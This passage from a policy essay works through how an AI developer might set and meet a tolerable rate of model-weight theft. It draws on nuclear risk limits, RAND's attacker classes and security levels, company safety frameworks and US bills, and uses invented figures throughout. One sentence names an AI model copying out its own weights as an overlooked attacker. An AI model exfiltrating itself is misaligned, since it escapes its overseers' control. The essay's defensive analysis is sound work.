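The figure of 1 in 10,000 appears twice in the table, once for damage to a reactor core that may harm nobody outside the plant and once for an attack that kills at least 100 people. A developer that borrows either figure has to apply it to a comparable event. The British figure is the highest risk the regulator would consider, and operators whose risk is below it still have to reduce it further where reasonably practicable. That duty matters when the developer chooses its controls.

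### Whether limits on accidents apply to theft

These limits were all written for accidents. The NRC's 1986 statement excluded sabotage because, the Commission said, it had no basis for measuring the risk. Engineers can measure how often pumps fail by watching thousands of them, but an intelligence service attempts a theft when its leaders decide to, and may change its method after seeing the defenses.

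That is a good reason to doubt any proof that a developer has met its limit, but a weaker reason to reject the limit itself. The number of deaths a company may risk causing doesn't obviously depend on whether they would result from a worn valve or a burglary. Thieves and attackers are to blame for what they do, but a company that stores explosives can't excuse a weak lock by blaming the burglar. An AI developer likewise chooses what to store and how well to guard it.

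Limits on the risk to one person, however, are poorly suited to model theft. The NRC's health goals protect people who live close to a plant, so few people run a risk near the limit. A stolen model could harm people anywhere. If everyone on Earth ran the NRC's permitted extra risk of 5 in 10 million a year, about 4,000 people would die each year on average. Each person's risk would still be negligible, so a developer needs a limit on the risk from the event as a whole.

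The number of companies the limit covers also matters. The invented board's 1 in 10,000 applies to one developer. If ten developers held equally dangerous models and each just met that limit, the world should expect a catastrophe about once in 1,000 years. A regulator who considered 1 in 10,000 right for the whole industry would have to limit each of the ten to 1 in 100,000, which would lower the invented developer's tolerable theft rate to 0.001.

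Nuclear regulators had one idea about sabotage that carries over well to AI. In 1980 the NRC's advisory committee on reactor safety doubted that anyone could show with great confidence that fuel melts much less often than once in 10,000 years, partly because of sabotage and earthquakes. It therefore proposed a separate limit on how often a melt may lead to a large release. By 1987 it was recommending that fewer than one melt in ten lead to a large release. Operators thus had to work on containing accidents as well as preventing them. An AI developer can't contain stolen weights, but before any theft it might, for instance, remove dangerous biology from the training data. That would lower the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe, even if the developer's estimate of the theft rate were badly wrong.

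### Proposals for AI

Researchers and regulators have proposed ways to set limits for AI, but few actual numbers. In *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems*, which reports a 2024 survey of 166 experts, Schuett, Choi and colleagues (2025) write that it is unclear which thresholds would be appropriate and how to set them.

Most developers use capability thresholds, which require them to add safeguards once a model can do something dangerous, such as giving real help to a novice who wants to make a biological weapon. Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024), in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, compare these with risk thresholds, which state directly how much risk is too much. One of their examples is a rule that an AI system must not raise the likelihood of cybercriminals causing a given amount of damage by more than a given number of percentage points. They consider risk thresholds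 more principled but harder to apply, because nobody can yet estimate the risks reliably. They recommend setting a risk threshold first, using it to help choose the capability thresholds, and relying mainly on the capability thresholds for everyday decisions.

For weight theft this is a sensible compromise, since a developer can test a model's abilities but can't observe the chance that a theft would kill people. But a capability threshold doesn't account for changes outside the model. If twice as many groups start trying to steal weights, the risk from the same model roughly doubles while its test scores stay the same. The developer therefore has to check periodically that the capability threshold still follows from the risk threshold.

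Campos and colleagues pair each measure of danger, such as a score on a test of hacking skill, with a measure of protection, such as a security level. In their fictional example, if a model solves 60% of the hacking exercises in Cybench, the developer must maintain security level 3 to keep the yearly risk of about $500 million in economic damage below 1%. Any two of risk tolerance, danger and protection determine the third. If the developer can't reach the required protection, it must pause development until it can.

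The same division applies to the invented developer. Dividing its tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year by a 1% chance of catastrophe per theft gives a limit of 0.01 thefts a year. The developer can also start from the security it has. With 0.24 thefts a year, it could keep only a model whose theft had at most a 1 in 2,400 chance of leading to a catastrophe. Campos and colleagues expect developers to start from their existing security in practice, because they have few safeguards to choose from against the worst risks and can more easily vary how capable their models are.

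They also compare a tolerance to a budget that a developer can divide among different dangers. The hypothetical board's tolerance of 1 in 10,000 covers theft alone. If the board split it equally between theft and customers' misuse of the model through the developer's own service, the tolerable theft rate would fall to 0.005.

European regulators have gone furthest toward requiring something like this. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models can sign the EU's Code of Practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026), the Code requires signatories to apply criteria for deciding whether a risk is acceptable and to include a safety margin. The margin has to allow for models that improve after assessment, tests that miss some of a model's capabilities, and people who get around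 the safeguards. But the Code also accepts purely qualitative estimates, such as "moderate", so a developer can sign it without stating a probability, and a margin around such an estimate is hard to check. Ziosi and colleagues find that developers often leave the margin out of their frameworks.

Several of the problems they list as unsolved bear directly on a limit for theft. Nobody has settled how to tie acceptance criteria to harms. The division at the start of this section is one attempt, and it is only as reliable as the 1% figure it uses. It is also unsettled how to combine risks when some can be measured better than others, and whether one unacceptable risk makes a whole model unacceptable. Some older fields let an operator accept a higher risk in one place in return for an equal reduction elsewhere. A developer might want to offset poor protection of its weights with excellent filters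 against misuse by customers. In principle it could, if it had sound numbers for both risks in the same unit. Without them, it would be guessing whether the reduction in one risk matched the increase in the other, and the filters would not stop misuse by someone who had stolen the weights.

### Counting models that anyone can download

So far the calculation counts every attack carried out with the stolen model as a result of the theft, but some attackers could have used another model instead. The marginal risk of a theft is the extra risk it creates compared with a baseline, such as a world in which everyone can already download a slightly weaker model.

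That baseline is rising fast. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites a 2024 estimate that downloadable models lagged behind the best closed ones by 5 to 22 months, depending on the task. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the lag at less than a year.

The tolerable theft rate can rise a great deal if the lag between the theft and the release of an equally dangerous downloadable model is short. Suppose attacks with the invented developer's stolen model would be spread evenly over the two years after the theft, and the lag was three months. Attackers would not need the stolen copy for the remaining 21 months, so the chance that a theft causes a catastrophe that would not otherwise have happened would fall from 1% to about 0.125%. The tolerable theft rate would rise from 0.01 to 0.08. With a lag of six months, it would rise to 0.04.

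There is a good case for taking into account what anyone can already download. Money a developer spends guarding it prevents no harm, and could have been spent on a danger the developer can still prevent. Some older fields also compare new risks with existing ones. European transport regulators use a French principle called GAMAB, roughly "overall at least as good", which requires that a new system bring no more risk than the best existing ones.

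However, a new train usually replaces an old one, while a new AI model adds to the models people have already downloaded. Nobody can recall those, so the baseline can rise but hardly fall. Ten releases in a row that each add a modest-looking 10% to the total risk would multiply it by about 2.6. Ziosi and colleagues describe this as a "boiling frog" problem. They also note that developers don't agree on a baseline. Some compare a model with what people can do unaided, some with their own previous model, and some with their competitors' models.

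Even nuclear safety goals can drift in this way, because they are set as a fraction of other risks. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance calculates that the permitted risk of prompt death near a plant would rise from 5 to 6.8 in 10 million if regulators counted recent accidental deaths from drug overdoses, which have increased for reasons unrelated to reactors.

Comparison with competitors also lets each developer excuse itself by pointing to the others. If two developers have equally dangerous models and equally poor security, each can reason that a thief it turned away would rob the other, so its own marginal risk is close to zero. Neither then improves its security, although together they could remove most of the risk. The same reasoning applies to publishing weights, since, as Özcan and colleagues point out, one company may release a model that another would consider too dangerous. *Evaluating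 AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) favors explicit tolerances partly because they let outsiders see when a company loosens one.

A developer can avoid most of this by letting the baseline affect only its estimate of harm, not its tolerance of 1 in 10,000. In that estimate, the analysts should count only models that people can already download, not a competitor's model that someone might steal, because the competitor can still prevent the theft. The developer should also publish the risk without any deduction, so that a regulator can add up the figures for the whole industry.

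A developer that wants the deduction should have to justify it. A short average lag doesn't show that a downloadable model matches the stolen one at the skill an attacker needs, and a thief may take a stronger, unreleased model. The invented developer has no tests showing that a downloadable model is as dangerous as its own, so it keeps the 1% and the limit of 0.01. If such a model appears, the developer can relax the protection of its old weights. By then it will probably have trained a stronger model, and its analysts will have to estimate the chance of catastrophe for that model from the beginning.

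## Who should set the limit

The invented developer got its limit of 0.01 thefts a year by dividing its tolerance of one catastrophe in 10,000 years by the 1% chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe. Better evidence about thieves and weapons could correct the 1%, which is a guess about the world. The tolerance is a judgment about how much danger the developer may impose on other people for the sake of its model, and an expert could not show that someone who considers it ten times too high is mistaken.

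Security engineers know the most about how likely model weights are to be stolen, but that gives them no special claim to decide how much risk a company may impose on other people. The people who would be endangered have a better claim to set that limit, although very few of them know what model weights are.

The US nuclear regulator divided the work in roughly this way. Its commissioners, whom the president appoints and the Senate confirms, chose the safety goals, and its staff turned them into limits on events inside a reactor. The division isn't clean, because the staff used pessimistic inputs, and how pessimistic to be depends partly on who should suffer if the estimate is wrong. The invented analysts face the same choice. If their 1% is an average of guesses that run as high as 10%, planning for the 10% guess would tighten the limit from 0.01 thefts a year to 0.001. The board should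 make that choice openly so that it isn't left to whoever fills in the spreadsheet.

### Risks that people already accept

In *Social Benefit versus Technological Risk* (1969), the American engineer Chauncey Starr tried to infer from people's behavior how much risk the public finds acceptable. He assumed that a society arrives by trial and error at a roughly acceptable balance between a technology's risks and its benefits. He compared the deaths per hour of exposure with the money people spent on or gained from activities such as driving, flying, skiing and using electricity. For similar benefits, people seemed to accept about a thousand times as much risk from activities they chose, such as skiing, as from those imposed on them, such as power generation. The accepted risk also rose roughly with the cube of the benefit.

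The gap between chosen and imposed risks is a reason for a strict limit on weight theft, because the victims of an attack with a stolen model would not have chosen the risk. But the cube rule could easily loosen the limit, since it depends on benefits that Starr himself described as "real or imagined". If the invented board persuaded itself that its model was three times as beneficial as it had thought, the rule would let it tolerate 27 times as much risk. Its limit would rise from 0.01 thefts a year to 0.27, and its present rate of 0.24 would fall within the limit without any improvement in security.

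Fischhoff, Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues examined this method and its rivals in *Acceptable Risk* (1981) and found value judgments in all of them. Accident statistics show what people have put up with, often without knowing the danger or having an alternative, so using them as a standard assumes that past risks were acceptable. A formal cost-benefit analysis requires someone to decide what a life is worth and whose gains count. Engineers who rely on professional judgment and follow good practice are also deciding how much safety their client should pay for. The invented board has already made such judgments twice, when it borrowed a British regulator's figure for deaths and when it set dollar limits on losses.

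Fischhoff and colleagues also argued that people accept a risk only as part of an option, along with its cost and benefit, and may reject the same risk when a better option is available. The board's 1 in 10,000 might be acceptable if the alternative were to give up a new class of medicines, but not if it were to wait six months for a more secure data center. Whoever sets the limit therefore needs to know the alternatives, and a developer in a hurry to launch has little reason to mention the option of waiting.

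### The developer as its own judge

For now, developers mostly set their own limits. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes an emerging consensus on regulating frontier AI by having developers implement and publish safety frameworks. Such rules can hold a company to its framework but largely let the company decide what the framework commits it to.

Under version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (July 2026), company experts draft a report on the risks of its models. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy, then decide whether the assessment is adequate and whether development or release may go ahead. They share the decision afterward with the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that appoints some of the company's directors but has no financial stake in the company.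 The report needs approval from the board and the trust only if marginal risk plays a major role in the decision, meaning that the company is relying on the danger other developers' models pose anyway.

This leaves the value question mostly to two executives. The policy recommends, for example, that all developers of sufficiently dangerous models make a strong argument that weight theft won't make catastrophe "significantly more likely". A security team can try to estimate the increase, but at Anthropic those two executives decide whether it is significant.

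Under OpenAI's April 2025 Preparedness Framework, the chief executive or a designee made the final decision, including whether to accept the risk remaining after safeguards. An internal Safety Advisory Group made recommendations, and the board could reverse the decision. Google DeepMind's February 2025 Frontier Safety Framework relied on internal councils instead. It named three as examples of bodies that might approve a response to a dangerous capability, so an outsider couldn't tell in advance which would decide.

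One reason to let developers set the limit is that they know their own models and defenses better than anyone outside does. They can also tighten a limit within days if a new model turns out to be more dangerous than expected. But they profit from going ahead. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, a GovAI post by Williams and Freund, recounts Anthropic's own admission that its earlier policy created a perverse incentive not to declare that a model had reached a dangerous level. Declaring it would have triggered expensive safeguards or even a pause.

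In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its implied promise to pause if it couldn't keep risks acceptable. It also moved RAND's security level 4, which is meant to protect weights from state attackers, from its own commitments to its recommendations for the whole industry. Williams and Freund find much of the reasoning sound and note that the old promise always had an escape clause, but they object that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer propose any changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The company can therefore revise a limit once it becomes inconvenient, which makes the limit weak protection for everyone else.

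Anthropic writes that third parties should probably govern all frontier developers and judge whether their safety arguments are adequate, because one company's restraint achieves little if the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The invented developer has a simpler reason to want someone else to choose its risk tolerance. Its board answers to shareholders, and the people an attack might kill have no say in its decisions.

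### Legislatures and regulators

Voters can remove legislators, and a limit set by the legislature would bind every developer in the country, so none would fall behind a domestic rival by obeying it. The legislature could also set a risk tolerance for the whole industry and have a regulator divide it among the developers, which no single company can do.

In September 2026 Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and a coalition of other groups urged the US Senate to have the government, instead of AI companies, set binding safety standards. Some companies now want something broadly similar. OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* calls on governments to enact safety and security requirements, and Microsoft's *AI Safety Can’t Wait* (2026) calls for mandatory government testing of the most advanced models before release. But the details of what companies propose can be less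 demanding. Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach* that a draft bill Anthropic circulated to lawmakers was much weaker than one already before Congress, and might have made it legally harder to stop the release of a dangerous model. If Hashim is right, a developer could lose the formal power to set its own limit and still have a large say in it.

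*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares three proposals that members of Congress had put forward by early December, none of which is law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department, set up evaluations of advanced models and let the government block dangerous ones. Senator Mark Kelly, an Arizona Democrat, proposes a different approach in *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026), which Targeted News Service dates to November 17.

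| Proposal | Who tests or examines | What the government decides |
|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act (revised) | Independent organizations | Whether to block a dangerous model, without binding safety standards |
| MONITOR Act | Independent organizations | Whether to approve each advanced model before release |
| SAFE AI Act (discussion draft) | Government evaluators inside companies | Safety standards, whether to block a model, and limits on how fast capabilities grow |
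| Kelly's framework | Federal examiners inside companies | Hazard levels, and the safeguards each level requires |

An official who blocks one model and allows another without a published standard is setting a tolerance case by case, and developers have to guess what it is. The SAFE AI Act would let them know the standard in advance. Hashim and colleagues consider it the strongest of the three bills, but they worry about its timing. The commerce secretary could order emergency halts almost immediately, but most other measures would take 18 months to come into force. Even if Congress passed the bill this month, those measures wouldn't apply until mid-2028.

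Under Kelly's plan, the standards agency NIST, the Energy Department's laboratories, and the defense, intelligence and health agencies would together publish hazard levels within six months. The levels would cover weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and loss of control. Kelly models them on the Energy Department's categories for nuclear facilities and on the biosafety levels for laboratories.

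A hazard level mainly describes how bad the result would be if the safeguards failed, and doesn't specify how often they may fail. The agencies would still set an acceptable failure rate implicitly when they chose the safeguards for each level. Safeguards that allow the invented developer one theft in ten years imply ten times the tolerance of safeguards that allow one in a hundred years. If the agencies stated the tolerance first, Congress and the public could object to it. Kelly would also keep the examiners out of business decisions, which may be difficult because postponing a model until its weights are safe is both a business decision and a safeguard.

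Congress must also decide how much to leave to the states. The original FRONTIER Act, from July, would have overridden new state laws on auditing, incident reporting and risk disclosure, according to the Foundation for American Innovation. None of the three current bills would override stronger state laws. A developer can hardly protect the same weights differently for each state, so the strictest state able to enforce its rule might in effect set the national limit.

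A regulator also needs enough skilled staff to tell whether a developer has met the limit. In its comments on a governance blueprint, the Institute for Security and Technology (2026) warns that requiring models to pass a government assessment before release constrains developers only to the extent that the agency doing the assessments can keep up with new models. The institute suggests that, because there are only about five frontier labs, the government might test models faster and more independently than the private assessors the blueprint assumed would do it.

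### Security agencies

Intelligence agencies know the most about state attackers, who contribute most to the invented developer's risk, so they have a strong claim to help estimate the attempt rates and the chances of success. They have a much weaker claim to set the tolerance, because an agency that wants to use a powerful model may be reluctant to see it delayed, and because its duty is to protect one country, while a stolen model could kill people in any country.

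They also work in secret, and recent American policy illustrates the drawbacks. The White House finished a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August 2026 but had not released it when CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026) appeared. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI*, points out that even which models it covers is unclear. Hashim and colleagues report that the White House's task force on superintelligence has since given frontier developers until December 31 to hire external safety auditors. Auditors can check whether a company meets a standard, but outsiders can't tell how much risk the standard allows if it is secret.

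The limit can be made public, because knowing that a developer tolerates one catastrophe in 10,000 years wouldn't help a thief. Some inputs to the risk estimate do have to stay secret, such as what an agency knows about a rival's plans.

### Courts and insurers

Liability law seems to avoid the need to set a numerical limit in advance. A developer that has to pay for the harm that follows a theft has a reason to keep improving its security as long as the improvements cost less than the harm they prevent. An insurer would add pressure by charging more for poor security or requiring particular controls.

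Courts still need some standard of carelessness. In a 1947 case about a barge that broke loose in New York harbor, the American judge Learned Hand reasoned that an owner is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the probability of the accident times the loss. The invented developer's expected loss is about $2 billion a year, so by Hand's reasoning it would be negligent to refuse a $500 million-a-year measure that halved its theft rate. A court that applied this rule to deaths would have to put a price on them, which the invented board was trying to avoid.

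Liability is also hard to apply to weight theft for other reasons. Courts would rule only after people had died. The victims' families might have to prove that the attackers used the stolen copy rather than a model that anyone can download. A company cannot pay more than it owns, so the prospect of losses beyond that amount has little influence on its choices. Insurers have no record of past thefts from which to calculate a premium.

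Lawmakers are nevertheless trying to strengthen liability. Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms* describes a House draft that would make it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers. The SAFE AI Act would make developers liable for their models' unintended actions against third parties, which doesn't obviously cover a deliberate attack by a thief. Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reports that senators have also discussed a duty of care, under which the commerce secretary could demand proof that developers are taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. Because the standard is "reasonable" steps, the secretary would decide how much risk is tolerable.

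The Institute for Security and Technology sees liability for severe harms as the backstop that would attach consequences to a developer's other obligations. That role seems right, because the prospect of a lawsuit can give a company a reason to obey a limit but is a poor way to determine what the limit should be.

### Asking the public

Pollsters have asked Americans about AI safety, but their questions are too general to help a board decide whether to tolerate a catastrophe every 1,000 years or every 100,000. Newsweek's *AI Regulations Take Center Stage in Congress With New Bipartisan Caucus* (2026) cites a Quinnipiac poll in which 91% thought the country should establish safety guardrails for AI and 74% said they didn't trust the leaders of AI companies. In spring 2025 Gallup asked 3,128 American adults whether the government should maintain rules for AI safety and data security even if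 AI develops more slowly, or develop AI as fast as possible even if that means fewer rules. Eighty percent chose the rules and 9% chose speed. These answers count against leaving the limit to developers, and Gallup's suggest that most people would accept some delay.

A pollster could ask about that directly, but the wording would probably affect the answer. A yearly chance of 1 in 10,000 is the same as a chance of about 1% over a century, but the second sounds worse.

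People may also want more safety than they have ever had. For *How Safe Is Safe Enough?* (1978), Fischhoff, Slovic, Lichtenstein and colleagues asked 76 people recruited through the League of Women Voters to judge how risky each of 30 activities and technologies was, and how much risk would be acceptable. They generally found the existing risks too high, which undercuts Starr's assumption that people accept the risks they live with. But survey respondents can ask for more safety without giving anything up to get it.

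A citizens' panel would have to consider what people would lose under a stricter limit. Organizers draw a few dozen people by lot, let them question experts who disagree with one another, and ask for a recommendation after several days. They could ask the panel to compare whole options, as Fischhoff and colleagues' argument suggests they should. The invented developer's panel might compare two options: keeping the model under present security, with a catastrophe expected about once in 400 years, or postponing it until the developer meets a stricter limit. The panel would hear what patients and customers stood to lose from the delay. Whoever writes the options has a lot of influence over the result, so the developer shouldn't write them. A panel drawn from one country can't represent people elsewhere who share the danger.

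### Until someone else decides

It is probably best for a legislature to set the tolerance after hearing from such panels, for security agencies to help estimate the risk, and for developers to work out how to meet the limit. Legislators would know less about AI than developers do, but they can draw on developers' knowledge more easily than developers can gain the right to decide for other people.

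The invented developer can't wait for that, because it already has weights to protect, but its board can at least make its own judgment harder to sway. The board publishes the tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year, its reasons, and the alternatives it rejected. Any board member can have the limit tightened immediately, pending a full review. Loosening it requires the consent of an outside panel whose members have no stake in the company, and takes effect only after six months, so the board can't loosen the limit for a launch planned for next month. Under these rules, the board keeps its limit of 0.01 thefts a year and gives it to the security team.

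## Turning the limit into a target attack-success probability and a security level

The invented developer's security team now has a limit of 0.01 thefts a year and a present theft rate of 0.24, and it has to close the gap mainly by lowering the chance that an attempt succeeds. One target for all attempts wouldn't work, because a defense that reliably stops criminals may hardly slow down an intelligence service. The team therefore divides the limit among its three classes of attacker, and divides each class's share by the number of attempts it expects:

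target attack-success probability = share of the limit ÷ attempt rate

### Dividing the limit among attackers

| Class of attacker (invented figures) | Share of the limit, in thefts per year | Attempts per year | Target success probability | Present success probability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal groups | 0.001 | 4 | 0.025% | 0.5% |
| Ordinary state operations | 0.004 | 1 | 0.4% | 10% |
| Top-priority state campaigns | 0.005 | 0.2 | 2.5% | 60% |
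| All three | 0.01 | 5.2 | | |

Each target is 20 to 25 times lower than the present probability. The target for criminals is very strict because they try most often. If they make four attempts a year and one in 4,000 succeeds, they steal the weights once in a thousand years on average.

The team set each class's share by dividing the thefts it now expects from that class by 24 and rounding. This method requires about the same proportional improvement against every class, but it has few other advantages, because the shares depend on where the developer's defenses are weak today. Equal shares would be just as arbitrary, and they would loosen the target for criminals to 0.083% and tighten the target for top-priority campaigns to 1.7%.

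It is better to divide the limit among attacker classes according to what it costs to prevent thefts by each. If another million dollars spent against criminals would prevent more thefts than a million spent against states, the developer should give criminals a smaller share of the limit and states a larger one, until an extra million would prevent equally many thefts by either group. In practice, this is hard to calculate because a defense such as a cap on the data that can leave the building works against every class at once, and there is no clear way to split its cost among them.

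The team could also consider what each kind of thief would do with the weights. If, as supposed earlier, 5% of thefts by criminals and 0.64% of thefts by states lead to a catastrophe, criminals would commit a tenth of the permitted thefts but cause almost half of the expected catastrophes. The total risk of catastrophe would exceed the board's tolerance of 1 in 10,000 a year by about 8%. Cutting the criminals' share from 0.001 to 0.0008 would bring the risk within the tolerance. The team keeps its round numbers because its figures for what thieves would do are uncertain by much more than 8%.

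More seriously, the shares use up the whole limit, leaving nothing for an attacker the team forgot to list, such as an AI model that copies out its own weights. If the team held back a tenth of the limit for such attackers, every target would fall by a tenth.

Dividing the limit differently helps little with top-priority campaigns. Even if the developer could stop every other attacker and allotted the entire 0.01 to these campaigns, it would stay within the limit only if at most 5% of them succeeded.

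### RAND's attackers and attack methods

The invented team's attacker classes come from RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights*, which also describes the security needed against each class. RAND defines an attacker by the people, time and money behind one operation, so the same intelligence service can fall into several classes depending on how much it cares about the target.

| Class | People | Time | Budget, up to | Typical examples |
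|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One, with limited expertise | Days | $1,000 | Hobbyist hackers |
| OC2 | One capable professional | Weeks | $10,000 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets |
| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, or one insider | Months | $1 million | Criminal syndicates, disgruntled employees |
| OC4 | 100, in several professions | A year | $10 million | Ordinary operations by intelligence agencies |
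| OC5 | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | $1 billion | The few operations a leading state cares about most |

RAND puts insiders in OC3 because defending against them takes about as much investment as defending against a criminal syndicate, although insiders have far less money and far more access. The invented developer has no separate class for insiders, so an attempt by a dishonest employee has to count as one of the four criminal attempts a year.

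The table also suggests how unstable an attempt rate can be. RAND estimates that the leading states can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, while the hypothetical developer expects one attempt a year from all of them together. If one government prioritized AI weights over some of its other targets, that rate could rise several times over without any increase in the government's hacking capacity.

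RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including 14 senior staff at frontier AI companies and six government security specialists, and compiled 38 attack methods in nine categories. Four categories are familiar from ordinary hacking: running unauthorized code, stealing passwords and other credentials, breaking access controls, and bypassing them, for instance by finding a forgotten copy of the weights on a poorly protected server. The other five are attacks specific to AI, unusual ways into a network (such as eavesdropping), physical intrusion, tampering with suppliers, and human intelligence (including bribery and blackmail).

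In the experts' feasibility scores for each method and class, 1 stands for a chance of success of up to 20%, 2 for 20 to 40%, 3 for 40 to 60%, 4 for 60 to 80%, and 5 for more than 80%. Here are seven of the 38:

| Method | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees (social engineering) | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Finding and using a software flaw unknown to its maker | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
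| Having many such flaws ready for use | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 | 5 |
| Bribing an employee | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Getting a spy hired | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Reaching a network with no outside connection | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Military takeover | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Of all the methods listed, 20 score 5 for OC5, but only two score 5 for OC3. Nine methods score 1 for every attacker class up to OC3 and higher for at least one class of state operation, so a company that has only worried about criminals may have no defense against those nine. The experts agreed fairly well about the weaker attackers but much less about the two state classes, which account for most of the hypothetical developer's risk.

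### The five security levels

RAND defines each security level by the class of attacker it should stop, so SL3 should stop OC3 attackers. For each level, RAND also lists the measures it considers roughly the minimum, including all those from the levels below.

A company reaches SL1 by using reputable cloud providers, requiring more than a password to log in, and keeping its software reasonably up to date. At SL2 it applies such basics everywhere and keeps its weights only on servers. SL3 assumes that an attacker is already inside, so only a few people are allowed to work with the weights, and they must use software that makes copying difficult. The company also has two independent layers of security. At SL4 it builds its most important protections into hardware instead of relying on software. These include a limit on how fast data can leave, and the number of independent layers rises to four.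 SL5 requires eight layers and a network with no outside connection, except for copies of the weights that are serving users. RAND judged in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible and that reaching it would probably take help from national security agencies.

A security level could in principle reach a very low attack-success probability by combining layers of defense. If an attacker has a 25% chance of getting through each of four independent layers, the chance of getting through all four is 0.25⁴, or about 0.4%, which is the invented developer's target for ordinary state operations. With eight independent layers, each could let through 63% of top-priority campaigns and the developer would still meet its 2.5% target for those campaigns. These calculations hold only if the layers fail independently, and a single failure may defeat several layers at once. For example, one bribed administrator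 may hold the keys to three of them, and a flaw in a widely used chip may undermine five.

A good score in one area doesn't make up for a bad one in another. A developer with excellent software security but no protection against bribery can still have its weights stolen through a bribed employee. RAND doesn't offer the levels as a certification standard for companies, and it leaves others to decide which level a given model needs.

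### What "likely" means

A security level is a claim about attack success for one class of attacker. For SL1 to SL4, RAND says the system "can likely thwart" attacks by the corresponding class, or "most" of them for SL2 and SL4. RAND makes a weaker claim for SL5, that the system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart most" top-priority operations. RAND gives no number for "likely", "plausibly" or "most".

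A system that stops six out of ten ordinary state operations stops "most" of them in the ordinary sense of the word. With one such operation a year, the invented developer could therefore be at SL4 and expect 0.4 thefts a year, 40 times its whole limit. RAND presumably didn't have so weak a system in mind, but the definition doesn't exclude it. The 95% that Dean requires in *Security Forecast* is much stricter but still not enough. One attempt in twenty would succeed, which is twice the invented target for top-priority campaigns and more than twelve times the target for ordinary state operations.

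RAND's feasibility scores correspond to ranges of probability, but they don't give the chance that an attack succeeds at each security level. RAND used the scores to decide which protective measures belong at which level. A measure against a particular attack method first appears at the lowest level whose attackers score above 1 for that method. A method that scores 1 for criminals may therefore have no specific countermeasure at SL3, even though a score of 1 allows a success chance of up to 20%, which is 800 times the invented 0.025% target for criminals. The real chance at SL3 should be far lower, since the scores assume only basic security and count partial successes. But the procedure doesn't tie the choice of measures to 0.025% or any other success probability.

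The experts also disagreed about what the upper levels achieve. Some thought the SL3 measures were enough to stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. For the invented developer, these views would imply that anywhere from almost none to almost all top-priority campaigns against SL5 would succeed.

The invented developer nevertheless needs SL5. However it divides the limit, it has to stop at least 95% of top-priority campaigns, and SL5 is the only level that aims to stop them. The developer should record the three target probabilities alongside the level, because its security team could otherwise consider the work finished once it has installed everything on RAND's list.

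Meeting the target for the strongest attacker doesn't guarantee that the risk from the others is low enough. A defense that stops 97.5% of top-priority campaigns should stop at least that share of ordinary state operations, but those happen five times as often. If 2.5% of them succeeded, they alone would cause 0.025 thefts a year.

### When the best available security is not enough

In an online discussion of RAND's levels, one participant suggested that security against states should mean a top-priority effort has an 80 to 90% chance of failing to steal the weights over two years. If the risk is the same in both years, the chance of getting through one year without a theft is the square root of the two-year figure, which is 89% for the lower end and 95% for the upper. So the thief has about a 5 to 11% chance of success for each year of effort.

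The invented developer's attempt rate counts whole campaigns, not years of campaigning, so the figure to multiply is the 10 to 20% chance that a two-year campaign succeeds. At 0.2 campaigns a year, this gives 0.02 to 0.04 thefts a year. (Multiplying 0.2 by the yearly 5 to 11% would give half of that, and would be wrong, because a two-year campaign gets two years' worth of chances.)

This is much better than the present 0.12, but the risk from top-priority campaigns alone would still be two to four times the developer's entire limit. The estimate may also be optimistic, since another participant in the discussion doubted that any measures could give 80% protection over two years to a file in daily use, and expected companies to refuse the necessary isolation anyway.

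If security can't get any better than this, the developer has three ways left to meet its limit.

A developer can hope for fewer attempts. At a success rate of 10%, top-priority campaigns would stay within their share of the limit if there were one every 20 years instead of every five. At 20%, there could be only one every 40 years. A developer can't make attempts less frequent on its own, but governments might, by agreeing not to steal each other's models or by threatening to retaliate. However, a spy agency that expects to go undetected has little reason to keep such an agreement.

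The developer can reduce the harm a theft would do. If the other two classes meet their targets, the total is 0.025 to 0.045 thefts a year. To stay within the board's tolerance of one catastrophe in 10,000 years, the chance that a theft leads to a catastrophe must then fall from 1% to between 0.4% and 0.2%. Removing dangerous biology from the training data might achieve that for some kinds of attack. The developer would also have to make very expensive thefts rarer, because the board's limits on financial losses allow only 0.02 thefts a year.

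The developer can instead avoid holding the weights, by not training the model or by deleting it. Of the three options, this is the only one the developer fully controls and the only one certain to work, provided nobody has already copied the weights.

A fourth temptation is to decide that 0.04 was tolerable all along. The hypothetical board can't do this alone, because it gave an outside panel a veto over any loosening of the limit.

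### Fixing the attacker instead of the yearly risk

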